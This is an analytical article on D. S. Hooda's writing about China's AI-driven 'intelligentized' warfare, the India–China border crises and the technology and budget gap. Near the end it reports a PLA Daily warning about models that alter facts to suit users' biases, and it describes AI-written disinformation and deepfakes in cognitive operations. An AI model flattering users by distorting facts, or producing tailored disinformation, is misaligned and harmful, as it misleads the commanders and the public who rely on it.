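# D. S. Hooda on China's "intelligentized" warfare and the India–China technology gap

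## Who is D. S. Hooda, and what changed on the India–China border in 2020?

Deependra Singh Hooda is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army who writes about how India can deter China. The two countries fought a war over their Himalayan border in 1962 and have never agreed where it runs. India has long counted on the mountains, and on its position beside the Indian Ocean's shipping routes, to offset China's greater military strength. Hooda thinks this reliance is becoming unsafe because a large enough Chinese lead in artificial intelligence and autonomous systems could cancel these advantages. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which comprises all of China's armed forces, is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which these technologies shape how a force finds targets, makes decisions and fights. Since India cannot match China weapon for weapon, Hooda wants it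 to choose a few technologies and reorganise its forces to use them.

### Career and papers

Hooda joined the 4th Gorkha Rifles, an infantry regiment, in December 1976 and served for forty years. Much of that service had little to do with China. According to his biography on the Delhi Policy Group's website, he fought insurgents in India's north-east, set up logistics for a United Nations mission to Ethiopia and Eritrea, and led relief work after the 2005 Kashmir earthquake. But he also served in the Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear weapons, and was responsible for the readiness of its land-based forces. From 2012 to 2016 he served in Jammu and Kashmir, first as a corps commander and then as head of Northern Command, whose area included Ladakh, the high desert region where India faces western Tibet. He was leading Northern Command when Indian and Chinese troops confronted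 each other at Chumar in 2014, and he retired in November 2016.

Hooda had commanded the stretch of border where the 2020 crisis broke out, and had left that post less than four years before. This experience makes what he writes about the terrain and the army's thinking more credible, but it also means he is partly judging a military posture he helped to run.

After retiring he co-founded the Council for Strategic and Defense Research, a think tank in New Delhi, and became a fellow for military strategy at the Delhi Policy Group, an older one. The council published the first of his main papers on China and the Delhi Policy Group the other five:

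- *Military Containment of China* (November 2020): Hooda compares how each side would fight a border war and concludes that India could deter China after a decade of selective investment and reform.
- *Establishing Military Deterrence against China* (September 2021): he argues that the gap in conventional forces will widen whatever India spends, and that India must compete in other ways.
- *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military* (February 2023): he sets out what the services need before AI is of much use to them, starting with shared data and connected networks.
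- *From Mountains to Microchips* (May 2023): he asks whether new technology will strengthen or weaken deterrence between the two countries.
- *Competing Forces* (July 2024): he compares their budgets, arms industries, force structures and doctrines.
- *Harnessing Commercial Technology for Future Wars* (September 2024): he uses Ukraine's experience with cheap drones and private software firms to argue for faster Indian procurement.

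In 2020 Hooda was writing mostly about missiles, airfields and mountain divisions, with AI as one item on a list of things to buy. By 2023 he was writing mainly about technology and how it would affect deterrence.

### The line and its standoffs

The Line of Actual Control (LAC) separates Indian-held from Chinese-held territory. No treaty defines it, and it is not marked on the ground. Each army patrols up to where it believes the line lies, so in places their patrol areas overlap. In the east, India regards the McMahon Line, a British-era boundary, as the border of its state of Arunachal Pradesh. China does not accept that line and claims much of the state. Pema Khandu, Arunachal's chief minister, has said that Indian soldiers go over to the other side and Chinese patrols sometimes cross to India's (Sultan, 2026, *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs ‘transgression, not intrusion’*).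 A standoff begins when one side blocks the other's way or refuses to leave.

For two decades after the 1962 war, India kept few troops close to the line and held its large forces in reserve. That changed in 1986, when PLA troops moved into the Sumdorong Chu area of Arunachal Pradesh. The Indian Army flew in a brigade and spent the following year strengthening its forward positions. The standoff took several years to settle. Hooda, drawing on the memoir of former national security adviser Shivshankar Menon, credits it with leading to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's 1988 visit to Beijing and the two governments' 1993 agreement to keep "peace and tranquility" along the LAC.

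Further agreements gave patrols rules for meeting each other without violence and, more importantly, let both governments set the dispute aside and pursue trade. A 2005 agreement said explicitly that differences over the boundary should not hold back the rest of the relationship (Krishnan 2026, *Asymmetry and Interdependence*).

Hooda complains that calm in these years made India complacent. India neglected its border roads while China was building in Tibet. The railway to the plateau, which opened in 2006, greatly cut the time the PLA would need to bring up troops. India decided the same year to build 73 strategic roads. It raised two new divisions for Arunachal Pradesh in 2010, and in 2013 it approved a Mountain Strike Corps meant to attack across the line, but a shortage of money left the corps only partly formed.

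Three more standoffs occurred in this period, at Depsang in 2013 and Chumar in 2014, both in Ladakh, and at Doklam in 2017. At Doklam, Indian troops physically stopped the Chinese from building a road on land that India considers Bhutanese. Hooda calls all three local incidents that the two sides resolved peacefully. That is true of the incidents themselves, but after Doklam China more than doubled the number of airbases, heliports and air defence sites within reach of the LAC, according to *The Crisis after the Crisis*, a study of the Ladakh confrontation by Australia's Lowy Institute.

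### The crisis of 2020 and what followed

In May 2020 the PLA crossed the LAC at several places in eastern Ladakh at nearly the same time, entering ground that India had customarily controlled. Both sides sent tens of thousands of troops, backed by tanks and aircraft. On 15 June soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley with improvised hand-held weapons. Twenty Indians and, according to the Lowy study, an unknown number of Chinese soldiers died. These were the first deaths on the LAC since 1975.

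In late August, Indian troops occupied heights on the Kailash Range, near Chushul. The peaks were on India's side of the line, but holding them gave India something to bargain with. Soldiers fired shots around the Pangong Tso lake, the first on the border in almost half a century. The general then in charge of Northern Command, Hooda's old post, later said that "we were absolutely on the brink" of war.

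In September 2020 the foreign ministers agreed in principle to separate their troops, but little happened until the corps commanders worked out a first phase the following January. The two governments announced a phased disengagement in February 2021. It was partial, and Chinese forces stayed in some areas that India had previously controlled, including the Depsang plain, the most militarily important of them. India had normally kept about one infantry division in Ladakh but had added two more, for a total of 40,000 to 50,000 soldiers in the east of the region. It also reassigned I Corps, one of the three strike corps it had kept for a war with Pakistan, to offensive operations against China.

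The standoff lasted four years. In October 2024 the two countries reached a patrolling agreement. Under it, their troops pulled back at Depsang and Demchok, the last places where they still confronted each other, and resumed patrols there. Krishnan thinks Indian manufacturers' heavy dependence on Chinese components and machinery hastened the deal.

Disengagement, though, only moves back troops who are in close contact. Sending the reinforcements home would be a further step, called de-escalation. The Lowy Institute study, written soon after the 2021 disengagement plan, predicted that at least one extra infantry division would stay in Ladakh permanently. In June 2026 the army still said its posture in the north would remain "firm, credible and combat-ready", according to a New Indian Express interview, *‘Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge’* (2026).

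In 2026 the tension moved east to Arunachal Pradesh. In July people living near the border village of Taksing reported Chinese troops and graffiti. The state's home minister rejected the allegations of encroachment, according to *'Social media rumours'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). But in October the head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, a paramilitary force that guards the frontier alongside the army, told his personnel that troops had faced off at several places in the state. Rana (2026) asked a retired general who had commanded troops there about these remarks, and the general's view became the article's headline, *'Face-offs with pla not new, but we must be alert'*. Khandu called the episodes "transgression, not intrusion". China calls its patrols routine, while India sees some of them as attempts to change the position on the ground, according to *China's Arunachal Gambit* (Roy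 Chowdhury, 2026).

Senior officers from the two armies had already met on 6 and 7 September, days before Xi Jinping came to New Delhi for a summit, and by 22 November they had finished nearly ten days of talks meant to ease tensions before winter (Outlook India, *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border*, 2026). *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that "de-escalation was visible" on the ground. But villagers near Taksing told the BBC that Chinese troops have occupied their grazing grounds and kept them from fetching their yaks, an account so far unverified (Mehta, *‘We Want To Take Our Land Back’*, 2026). On present evidence, the Arunachal face-offs look more like the standoffs of 2013 and 2014 than like Galwan, but they do suggest that the 2024 agreement settled a crisis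 in Ladakh and left the wider dispute largely unchanged.

### Why Hooda thought 2020 was different

In September 2021, Hooda described the PLA's actions in Ladakh as "completely different from the past", only partly because of the deaths.

One was surprise, which he wrote that the PLA had achieved at both the tactical and strategic levels, because India had foreseen neither the particular moves nor the decision to make them. He had complained in the 2020 paper that events routinely exposed the gaps in India's intelligence, and he wanted more technical and human intelligence along the northern border.

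He also saw a "complete disregard" for the border agreements. If China would set aside rules that had kept the peace since 1993, India's planners could no longer assume that a confrontation would stay within them. The Indian government drew the same lesson. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in 2021 that India could not continue business as usual with tension on the border, which reversed the principle of 2005. Krishnan points out that China continued to defend that principle.

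The most important conclusion for Hooda's later work was that India's military deterrence had "already weakened to a certain extent", which he inferred from China's having used force at all. This inference is weaker than the other two points. Deterrence depends on what the other side believes, and Hooda offers no Chinese evidence about that. By his own account, India's posture aimed to stop the PLA from starting a *major* conflict. No such conflict took place, and in November 2020 he still thought China was unlikely to risk one, because it would be too bloody and victory would be uncertain. The PLA had also made limited moves along the line before, in 1986, 2013 and 2014.

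The scale changed in 2020. China made several incursions at once, backed them with large forces, and then held the ground for months or years. India's deployments had not prevented this, but they may never have been able to, in which case 2020 exposed an old weakness and does not prove a decline. The Lowy study raises the possibility that Doklam prompted the Chinese build-up before the crisis by showing the PLA that it was at a tactical disadvantage on parts of the border. The evidence supports little more than Hooda's qualified "to a certain extent".

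### Denial and punishment

Hooda divides deterrence into the usual two kinds. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it "infeasible or unlikely to succeed", in the definition he quotes. Indian posts along the LAC are an example. Soldiers hold them year-round to blunt a first Chinese assault until reserves arrive. If the PLA expects to be held up at those posts, it has little reason to attack.

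Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with damage somewhere other than the place under attack. The PLA might expect to take a ridge in Ladakh and still hold back, because India could fire missiles at the railway network in Tibet. That example comes from the 2021 Delhi Policy Group paper, in which Hooda also names Chinese shipping, satellites and national infrastructure as possible targets.

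Indian strategy had been moving towards punishment since the mid-2000s. The army described this as a shift from "defensive" to "dissuasive" deterrence, and its main instrument was the strike corps, which would carry a war across the LAC into Tibet. Besides punishing China, an attack just over the line could relieve the defenders or win ground for a later exchange, much as the Kailash heights served India in 2020.

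Deterrence by denial fails if China comes to think it can win quickly and with few losses at a point of its choosing, and Hooda believed in 2021 that this would become harder to prevent as Chinese power grew. Deterrence by punishment depends on China believing that India would widen a war over a remote valley. One objection to punishment is that striking Tibet's railways or China's satellites would enlarge the conflict, but Hooda replies that this prospect is what might deter China. The Lowy study instead advises India to concentrate on denial. Hooda leaned back toward denial in *From Mountains to Microchips*, where he urged the military to prioritize technologies that strengthen it.

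Either way, soldiers in mountain posts can stop the PLA from winning only if it has to fight its way through them, but Hooda expects the PLA to begin the war from a distance.

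## What is intelligentized warfare, and how does Hooda expect China to fight India?

The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. A mechanized force relies on the firepower of tanks, aircraft and ships. An informatized force connects those weapons to satellites, radars and command posts, so that a missile battery can hit a target that a distant sensor has found. In an intelligentized force, AI sorts the sensor data, suggests what to attack and steers some of the weapons.

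H. S. Panag, another retired head of India's Northern Command, traces the changing terms in China's defence white papers in his 2022 column for ThePrint, *China is preparing for a full-spectrum AI war*. The 2004 white paper set the aim of winning "local wars under conditions of informationisation". The 2019 edition described war as "evolving in form towards informationised warfare", with intelligent warfare "on the horizon". Hooda quotes the same sentence in a version that has "intelligentised". The sentence describes even networked warfare as still taking shape, and AI-led warfare as further off.

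Under the official timetable, the PLA was to finish mechanizing by 2020, speed up the combined development of all three stages by its centenary in 2027, modernize fully by 2035 and become a world-class force by 2049. The Japanese army colonel Takagi (2025) points out in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that Xi Jinping did not mention intelligentization at the Communist Party's 2017 congress but mentioned it three times at the next one, in 2022.

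Informatized and intelligentized warfare share a theory of victory that the PLA calls system confrontation. The PLA aims to break the networks that carry information from an enemy's sensors to its commanders and weapons before it has to destroy the forces that use them. Pravin Sawhney, who edits the Indian defence magazine *FORCE*, writes that if a sensor can reach a weapon only through one rigid link, an enemy can disable both by cutting that link (Sawhney, in *The art and science of war needs a relook*). An Indian missile battery could then be undamaged and fully loaded but have no target information. Hooda adds that the PLA expects an enemy in this condition to lose the will to fight. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?*, Chinese planners want AI to find the vulnerable points in an opponent's network and recommend strikes on them.

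### Four concepts

In his 2023 brief for the Delhi Policy Group, Hooda lists four ways of fighting that the PLA is exploring for intelligentized warfare. The list comes from a 2021 Pentagon report, and he does not explain it.

The first is attrition warfare by intelligent swarms. Takagi read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published in 2023. Some of the writers compare a swarm of unmanned weapons to a flock of birds or a colony of bees. No central controller directs the swarm. Each machine reacts to the others, and together they can do things that none could do alone. The attrition presumably comes from numbers, because a mountain post that shoots down most of a swarm has still used up its ammunition.

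Cross-domain mobile warfare is harder to define. The name suggests forces that move and strike across land, air, sea and space to go around a defence. Takagi found a proposal that would fit, in which groups of autonomous craft take control of the deep sea and then attack surface ships from below. In the Himalayas, the equivalent might be drones that fly over a ridge that infantry would have to climb.

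In an AI-based space confrontation, China would presumably use AI to track and disable an enemy's satellites while protecting its own. Sawhney lists the available weapons, including ground-launched missiles, satellites that attack other satellites, jammers and cyberattacks. India could lose reconnaissance, communications and navigation.

Cognitive control operations target people. The methods in the *PLA Daily* articles resemble those of online advertising. Analysts would collect data on what people read and buy, work out what influences them, and send them disinformation or deepfakes tailored to them. Language models would help write the material.

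Hooda's list leaves out helping commanders make decisions, the use of AI that Chinese military writers discuss most. Of the 132 articles that mentioned intelligentization, Takagi counted 40 on this use, 27 on unmanned weapons and 14 on cognitive operations. On that evidence, the PLA is at least as interested in AI that helps commanders as in unmanned weapons.

### The reforms behind it

Until 2015 the army dominated the PLA, and the services did little planning together, which Hooda counts as a major weakness. Xi's reforms replaced seven military regions with five joint theatre commands. The Western Theatre Command, which faces India, is the largest by area. The reforms also made the missile force a full service, the Rocket Force, and turned many army divisions into smaller combined-arms brigades.

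Hooda considered the Strategic Support Force, which combined space, cyber, electronic and psychological operations, the most important new body. In 2021 he credited it with bringing "efficiencies and synergy" to space operations. By 2023 he was calling it the leader in acquiring technology, with heavy investment in AI for surveillance, autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare and target recognition.

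China dissolved its Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024 and replaced it with separate arms for aerospace, cyberspace and information support. All three report directly to the Central Military Commission, the party body that Xi chairs and that commands the armed forces (FORCE). Hooda notes the change in his 2024 paper for the Delhi Policy Group and acknowledges that little is known about what the new Information Support Force does in detail.

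Eleven months before China broke up the Strategic Support Force, Hooda suggested that India put its cyber, space, electronic and information warfare under one joint command. He can no longer cite that force as the arrangement that works for the PLA. But the split does not prove that his idea was bad, since the three arms still answer to the same commission and China has not shown that the old force failed.

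### The war Hooda described in 2020

In *Military Containment of China*, Hooda expects China to fight for a political result. The PLA would want a "sharp victory" in a few chosen places, enough to show that China is stronger and make India accept peace on Chinese terms. It would not try to hold large areas of Indian territory.

In Hooda's scenario, the war begins with a quiet build-up. Troops move into Tibet by rail and road, fighters fill the PLA's 14 airbases there, and long-range air defence missiles go up around them. Submarines leave for the Indian Ocean, where China's trade routes are exposed. Hooda assumes that India would not attack these forces, because nobody has declared war.

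However, India would have some warning, and it is better placed to use it than in May 2020. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lalwani (2026) puts the number of Indian reinforcements still at the border at more than 60,000. Lalwani also describes a continuing Chinese build-up in the western theatre, which would leave the PLA with less to move.

China would then fire ballistic missiles at Indian military airfields and other strategic targets. The Indian Air Force flies from bases in the plains, so its aircraft can take off with full loads, which Chinese aircraft cannot do in Tibet's thin air. Closing the runways would remove that advantage.

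At the same time, the PLA attacks India's command networks with jamming and cyber operations and uses psychological operations to confuse the people who depend on them. Ground troops advance only after these attacks, with limited aims. Massed artillery covers them as they take key terrain, and precision strikes on bridges and roads delay Indian reinforcements. Hooda rules out a large airborne assault because he doubts that China could control the air well enough. He declines to guess who would win.

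More recent evidence supports Hooda's account of China's opening moves. Modern Diplomacy's *China’s Rising Military Power* (2026) reports that China's revised strategic guidelines allow the early, selective use of long-range precision strikes, with cyber and space support, to paralyse an opponent's decision-making.

Hooda's 2020 war scenario does not include AI. Everything the PLA does in it belongs to the informatized stage, and his 2023 brief on AI and deterrence does not revisit it. Reading the scenario as a picture of intelligentized war combines two arguments that he made separately.

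### Thirty-six missiles and Kadena

Hooda cites a 2015 estimate by RAND, an American research organisation, that 36 ballistic missiles could stop fighters from using Kadena, a US airbase in Okinawa, Japan, for four days. Kadena has two runways, each 12,000 feet long. Hooda notes that Indian bases have shorter runways and little defence against ballistic missiles, implying that they would be easier to close.

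The comparison is reasonable for a single base. A fighter can use any undamaged stretch of runway that is long enough, so an attacker has to cut a long runway in more places than a short one. The comparison is weaker for the air force as a whole, because India has many airfields within reach of the border and can move aircraft between them.

An estimate made with India in mind is also far higher. Desai (2026), writing for an Indian air-power think tank, quotes a March 2020 Harvard University study that estimates it would take 220 ballistic missiles to shut one airfield for 24 hours. Shutting three airfields would take 660 a day, and China would use up its 1,000 to 1,200 short- and medium-range missiles in less than two days.

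RAND's figure works out at nine missiles for each day that a base is closed, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 24. Different assumptions about warhead type, accuracy and how fast engineers can fill craters probably explain most of the gap. With 600 missiles, the PLA could close 16 bases for four days at RAND's rate for Kadena, but only two bases for one day at the higher rate.

Hooda wrote in his 2021 paper that China had 600 short-range ballistic missiles. A year earlier, he had put the number at about 1,200. He does not explain the change, and nothing in the later paper suggests that China had scrapped half its missiles. Most likely, he used a different source. The 2020 paper links to a 2019 report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, while the missile section of the 2021 paper relies on the Pentagon's 2020 report to Congress.

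Hooda did not change his argument when the number changed, although he should have made it more cautious. In the 2021 paper, 600 missiles have to cover airbases, communication centres and other strategic targets. Both totals also count missiles across all of China, which keeps most of them in the east for a war over Taiwan. Desai warns that China could still use those against India, but it would then have fewer for Taiwan. Hooda's evidence supports the claim that a first strike could disrupt Indian air operations at a number of bases for some days, but not that the PLA could keep the Indian Air Force on the ground throughout a war.

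### Sawhney and Panag on how soon

Sawhney thinks Hooda and other Indian generals have badly underestimated the danger. In autumn 2020 he attacked *How To Break The Impasse* (2020), a magazine article by Hooda and another retired general, Rakesh Sharma. He quotes Hooda as calling the Indian forces "well-geared and prepared" for escalation to conventional war, and dismisses this as "misplaced and misleading" (Sawhney, in *Game of Thrones*). He objects that the troops rushed to Ladakh were still building shelters, had not calibrated their weapons and had not trained much at that altitude. His larger complaint is that the generals were planning for a 1980s war of soldiers and aircraft, while the PLA was preparing to fight with missiles, cyberattacks and satellites, and would be ready for intelligentized war by 2025.

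The complaint about readiness is specific and may well have been right. The larger complaint doesn't fit Hooda well, because within weeks he had published the scenario above, in which the PLA avoids bloody fighting on the border and fights from afar with missiles, cyberattacks and jamming. The two men agree about how the war would start but disagree about how far it would go.

Sawhney writes in his 2022 book that India could lose a war with China within ten days, and with it Arunachal Pradesh and Ladakh (Sawhney, in *The Last War*). An extract describes missiles destroying most of India's combat aircraft on the ground and the PLA controlling the air within 48 hours (Sawhney, in *How Will a India-China War Pan Out?*). The missiles also hit fuel tanks and ammunition bunkers, so repairing a runway would achieve little. In the scenario, swarms of autonomous missiles choose how to destroy an air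 defence unit.

Sawhney's answer to the problem of numbers is that China would work out how many missiles it needed and build them in advance. That is possible, but the war would then depend on years of production aimed at India, which foreign intelligence services would have a fair chance of noticing. The extract doesn't estimate how many missiles the plan would take. According to a review by Datta (2022), *India's China war*, the book opens with a scenario set in February 2024. That date passed without a war, but this counts for little against Sawhney, because his claim was about what China could do, and he had himself written in 2020 that the PLA "will not go to war".

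Panag accepted nearly all of this except the dates. He expected the PLA to need a decade, until about 2032, to acquire the capabilities in Sawhney's book, and another decade for AI to spread to every part of its operations. He thought that if India used the first decade to reform, it could hold China to a stalemate.

Hooda gives no date for intelligentized war. Panag's forecast has so far been closer than Sawhney's. In July 2026, after Sawhney's deadline had passed, Xi was still telling the PLA to "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). But Panag's forecast may still prove too slow. He wrote before the boom in large language models, and in December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had been catching up with the United States in generative AI (DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s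 progress on LLMs* (2025)).

### What the PLA has done with AI

Most of the public evidence concerns research and purchasing. Reuters found that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence (Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Others have built intelligence tools on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These tools turn intercepted signals, satellite images and public sources into assessments and early warnings for commanders.

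According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a US congressional report of November 2026 found that the PLA is using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training, including exercises in "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Procurement records show that it also sought servers to run these models for a command system. These records are evidence only of what the PLA wanted to buy, and the report also covers ordinary uses such as writing medical records. Still, the cyber exercises are directly relevant to the part of Hooda's scenario in which the PLA attacks India's command networks.

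None of this amounts to AI directing a large operation, and the Takshashila Institution sees a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what PLA writers expect. That gap should only partly reassure India, because the war Hooda described in 2020 needs missiles, jammers and hackers, which China already has. If AI arrives late, China could still fight that war, though more slowly and clumsily.

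Chinese officers also disagree about how much to hand over to machines. The head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, a major general, argued in a leading military journal in 2026 that AI should automate decisions in real time (Sizov (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*). *PLA Daily* has been more conservative. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles and found that the number placing the final decision with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI grew proportionally less, from 967 articles to 2,513.

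Lim cautions that the counts come from keyword searches of an official newspaper, so they show the position the institution has approved, not what its units do. Shivane (2025), a retired Indian general, believes that practice is moving the other way, towards weapons that choose targets by preset rules while humans only supervise. Both could be right, since the position in *PLA Daily* allows commanders to delegate limited autonomy as long as they can step in.

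In the articles Takagi read, the writers also worry that battlefield data is incomplete and full of deliberate deception, that an enemy could poison the data, and that unmanned weapons could start a war by accident. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows these dangers and is betting on AI anyway, because it believes that first-class armies design the next form of war while others merely respond to it.

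Hooda's main doubt about the PLA concerned its people. In 2020 he described a hierarchical force in which decisions come from the top and junior commanders have little freedom to act. His scenario would be difficult for such a force because missile, cyber, air and ground units would have to act in the right order within hours and adjust when something failed.

China's high command has since shrunk. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Five of the six officers whom Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone, and the one who remains has never commanded troops in the field. Lim thinks Xi hopes that AI will make up for commanders he does not trust. In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned of the "severe threat" from models that alter facts to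 suit a user's biases (Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Such a model would do the most harm in the kind of force that Hooda describes, where subordinates seldom act on their own judgment.

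## How wide is the technology gap, and why does Hooda think it makes conflict more likely?

The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. China spends three to four times as much as India on its military, but it may spend more than thirty times as much on military AI. In the table below, the research figures come from *From Mountains to Microchips*, Hooda's May 2023 brief for the Delhi Policy Group, and the AI figures come from his February 2023 brief for the same group. The estimates of total military spending come from SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets. The official budgets come from China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026) and from The Tribune (2026), an Indian newspaper.

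| Measure | China | India | China's figure as a multiple of India's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget, 2026 | $276.9 billion | $85.3 billion | 3.2 |
| Estimated military spending, 2025 | $336 billion | $92.1 billion | 3.6 |
| National research and development, 2022 | $551 billion | $65.2 billion | 8.5 |
| Military research and development, 2023 | about $45 billion | about $3 billion | 15 |
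| Military AI, per year (estimates from 2021 for China, 2023 for India) | $1.6–2.7 billion | about $50 million | 32–54 |

### Defence budgets

In 2021 Hooda put China's official defence budget at more than $200 billion, three times India's. About 40% of it went on equipment, which was more than India's whole defence budget. In his 2024 paper *Competing Forces* for the Delhi Policy Group, he expected the gap to keep growing.

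The gap in military spending has grown slowly. SIPRI's growth rates imply that China spent about 3.1 times as much as India in 2016 and 3.6 times as much in 2025. In 2025, though, India's spending rose faster than China's, by 8.9% compared with 7.4%, partly because of a four-day conflict with Pakistan that May. India would find it hard to catch up by devoting more of its GDP to its military, since it already spends 2.3%, compared with China's 1.7%.

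Hooda warned in 2020 against drawing direct conclusions from the two countries' total numbers of aircraft and ships, because China also has to prepare for conflicts over Taiwan and in the Pacific. A year later he cited a count of 101 modern Chinese fighters in the theatre facing India, against about 122 comparable Indian aircraft. But India divides its forces too. Tarapore (2026), in *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*, cites a count of about twenty Indian army divisions assigned against Pakistan and sixteen against China.

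### Research spending

Hooda's figure of $45 billion for Chinese military research is a rough estimate, and he acknowledges that nobody outside China knows the exact amount. He takes an estimate that China spends about 20% of its defence budget on research and applies it to the official budget. If the true share were 10%, the ratio of Chinese to Indian spending would fall from 15 to between 7 and 8. Using 20% of the 2026 budget would give about $55 billion.

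The Indian figure is more reliable, and it supports Hooda's argument even without a comparison to China. Research will take 3.7% of India's defence budget in 2026–27, down from 4.7% in 2014–15, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian group that analyses government budgets. That is about $3.2 billion, most of which goes to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the state military research body. Hooda (2024) called DRDO's allocation "grossly insufficient" for emerging technologies and noted that more than half of its capital budget goes into strategic systems. The defence ministry wants to raise research to about 10% of the defence budget over the next decade.

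The national research totals also look too large for the stated shares of GDP, though for a different reason. Hooda writes that China spends 2.1% of its GDP on research and India 0.7%. If $551 billion is 2.1% of China's GDP, its economy is worth about $26 trillion, and the same calculation gives $9.3 trillion for India. At market exchange rates, SIPRI's figures imply much smaller economies of about $19.8 trillion and $4.0 trillion, even though they are for 2025, three years later.

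The totals are therefore almost certainly in purchasing-power terms, which adjust for lower prices and wages in poorer countries, though Hooda does not mention this. This makes the gap look narrower than it would at market rates. Applying his percentages to the two economies at their 2025 market values gives about $415 billion for China and $28 billion for India, a ratio of 15 instead of 8.5. Purchasing-power figures are a better guide to how many engineers a country can employ, while market-rate figures are a better guide to how much foreign laboratory equipment it can buy. Hooda's military research figures are at market rates, so dividing them by his national totals would not give the military share of each country's research.

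He also cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker, which ranks countries by their share of the most highly cited research papers in each field. In the 2023 edition, China led in four of six fields in defence, space, robotics and transport, including drone swarms and advanced aircraft engines. India ranked in the top five in only two of those six fields, but in nine of ten fields in AI, computing and communications.

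Hooda takes this as evidence of India's potential, and a count of papers can support little more than that. When he wrote, India had not yet developed its own armed drone. The tracker could also overstate China's military lead, because a country can publish much-cited papers on engines long before it can build a working fighter engine.

### The AI budgets

The largest ratio in the table, Hooda's "more than 30 times", compares China's estimated military spending on AI with India's planned spending. India's defence ministry decided to give its AI project agency Rs 100 crore a year (a crore is ten million), and the army, navy and air force were each to set aside the same amount, for a total of Rs 400 crore, or about $50 million. For China, Hooda cites second-hand a 2021 estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the PLA spent $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion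 a year on AI research and procurement, about the same as the US military. That is 32 to 54 times the Indian total.

The ratio does suggest how little priority India gave to AI. The Georgetown estimate is 0.7% to 1.2% of the Chinese defence budget figure Hooda used. The same share of India's budget would have been roughly $500 million to $850 million, ten to seventeen times what India allocated. So most of the gap comes from how India chose to spend its budget, and only a small part from China's budget being larger.

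The ratio doesn't measure how much better China's military AI is. The Indian figure covers money set aside for designated AI projects and may miss AI inside equipment the services buy under other headings. One Indian order for a drone swarm, worth Rs 300 crore, equalled three-quarters of a year's AI allocation. The Chinese figure is an outsider's estimate with a wider scope. Both figures are also old. Military AI has since come to depend more on commercial models, such as the DeepSeek models the PLA has adapted, and a military can use some of these without paying to develop them.

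### Why India lags

Hooda says India adopts military technology more slowly because it spends little on research and because Indian industry cannot yet develop and produce the most sophisticated weapons. India therefore imports them, but exporting countries rarely share their best technology, so imports do not close the gap.

India was the world's largest arms importer in 2018–22, the period Hooda cites in his 2023 brief. His 2024 paper puts India's share of world arms imports at 9.8% for 2019–23, compared with 2.9% for China. In 2021–25 India came second to Ukraine, with 8.2%, according to a SIPRI fact sheet (2026). China fell to 21st because it makes more of its own weapons. Its imports dropped by 72% from the previous five years, while India's dropped by 4%. India has ordered or plans to order up to 140 French combat aircraft and six German submarines, so SIPRI expects its reliance on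 foreign suppliers to continue and probably increase.

Since 2020 the government has tried to change this through a policy called Atmanirbhar Bharat, or Self-Reliant India. The policy bans imports of listed items after set dates to give Indian firms a guaranteed market. By 2023 the lists covered 411 items, and the last bans are due in 2032. Separate lists for state-owned defence firms cover 5,012 items, and by December 2024 India was making 61% of them at home, according to PRS Legislative Research.

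The results by 2026 are mixed. Tarapore writes that the early import bans often covered equipment that Indian firms already made, so at first they created little new production. Defence exports rose from Rs 1,522 crore in 2016–17 to Rs 26,848 crore in 2025–26, but most of the growth came from components, such as the fuselages that Boeing makes in India for its Apache helicopters. Domestic production has grown by about 8% a year but would have to grow by 18% a year to meet the government's 2028–29 target.

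High-technology projects have fared worst. India approved the Tejas light fighter in 1983, and the air force received it in 2016. Deliveries of an improved version were due to start in February 2024 and are late. India still depends entirely on foreign jet engines. The air force has shrunk to 29 fighter squadrons, fewer than the 42 it is authorised to have. In May 2025 its chief said he could not think of a single project that had finished on time. In February 2026 the defence ministry approved the purchase of 114 more French Rafale fighters, most of which India is to build itself.

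Hooda supports self-reliance but wrote in 2023 that nobody should expect short-term results. In 2024 he added that the import bans could hold back the forces' capabilities in the meantime. India's first Chief of Defence Staff, the country's senior military officer, had said in 2020 that the services should accept Indian weapons that met only 70% of their technical requirements until industry improved. That approach may make sense over twenty years, but for now it widens the gap that worries Hooda.

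### From a technology gap to a conflict

Hooda begins his argument about deterrence with the geographic advantages that have protected India so far. The Himalayan watershed makes it very hard for the PLA to launch a major offensive across the LAC. Chinese aircraft flying from Tibet's high airfields cannot carry full loads. At sea, Chinese warships have to enter the Indian Ocean through narrow straits that the Indian Navy can dominate, and the shipping lanes there carry 80% of China's oil imports. China therefore had good reason not to seek a decisive victory, since it could not be confident of winning one.

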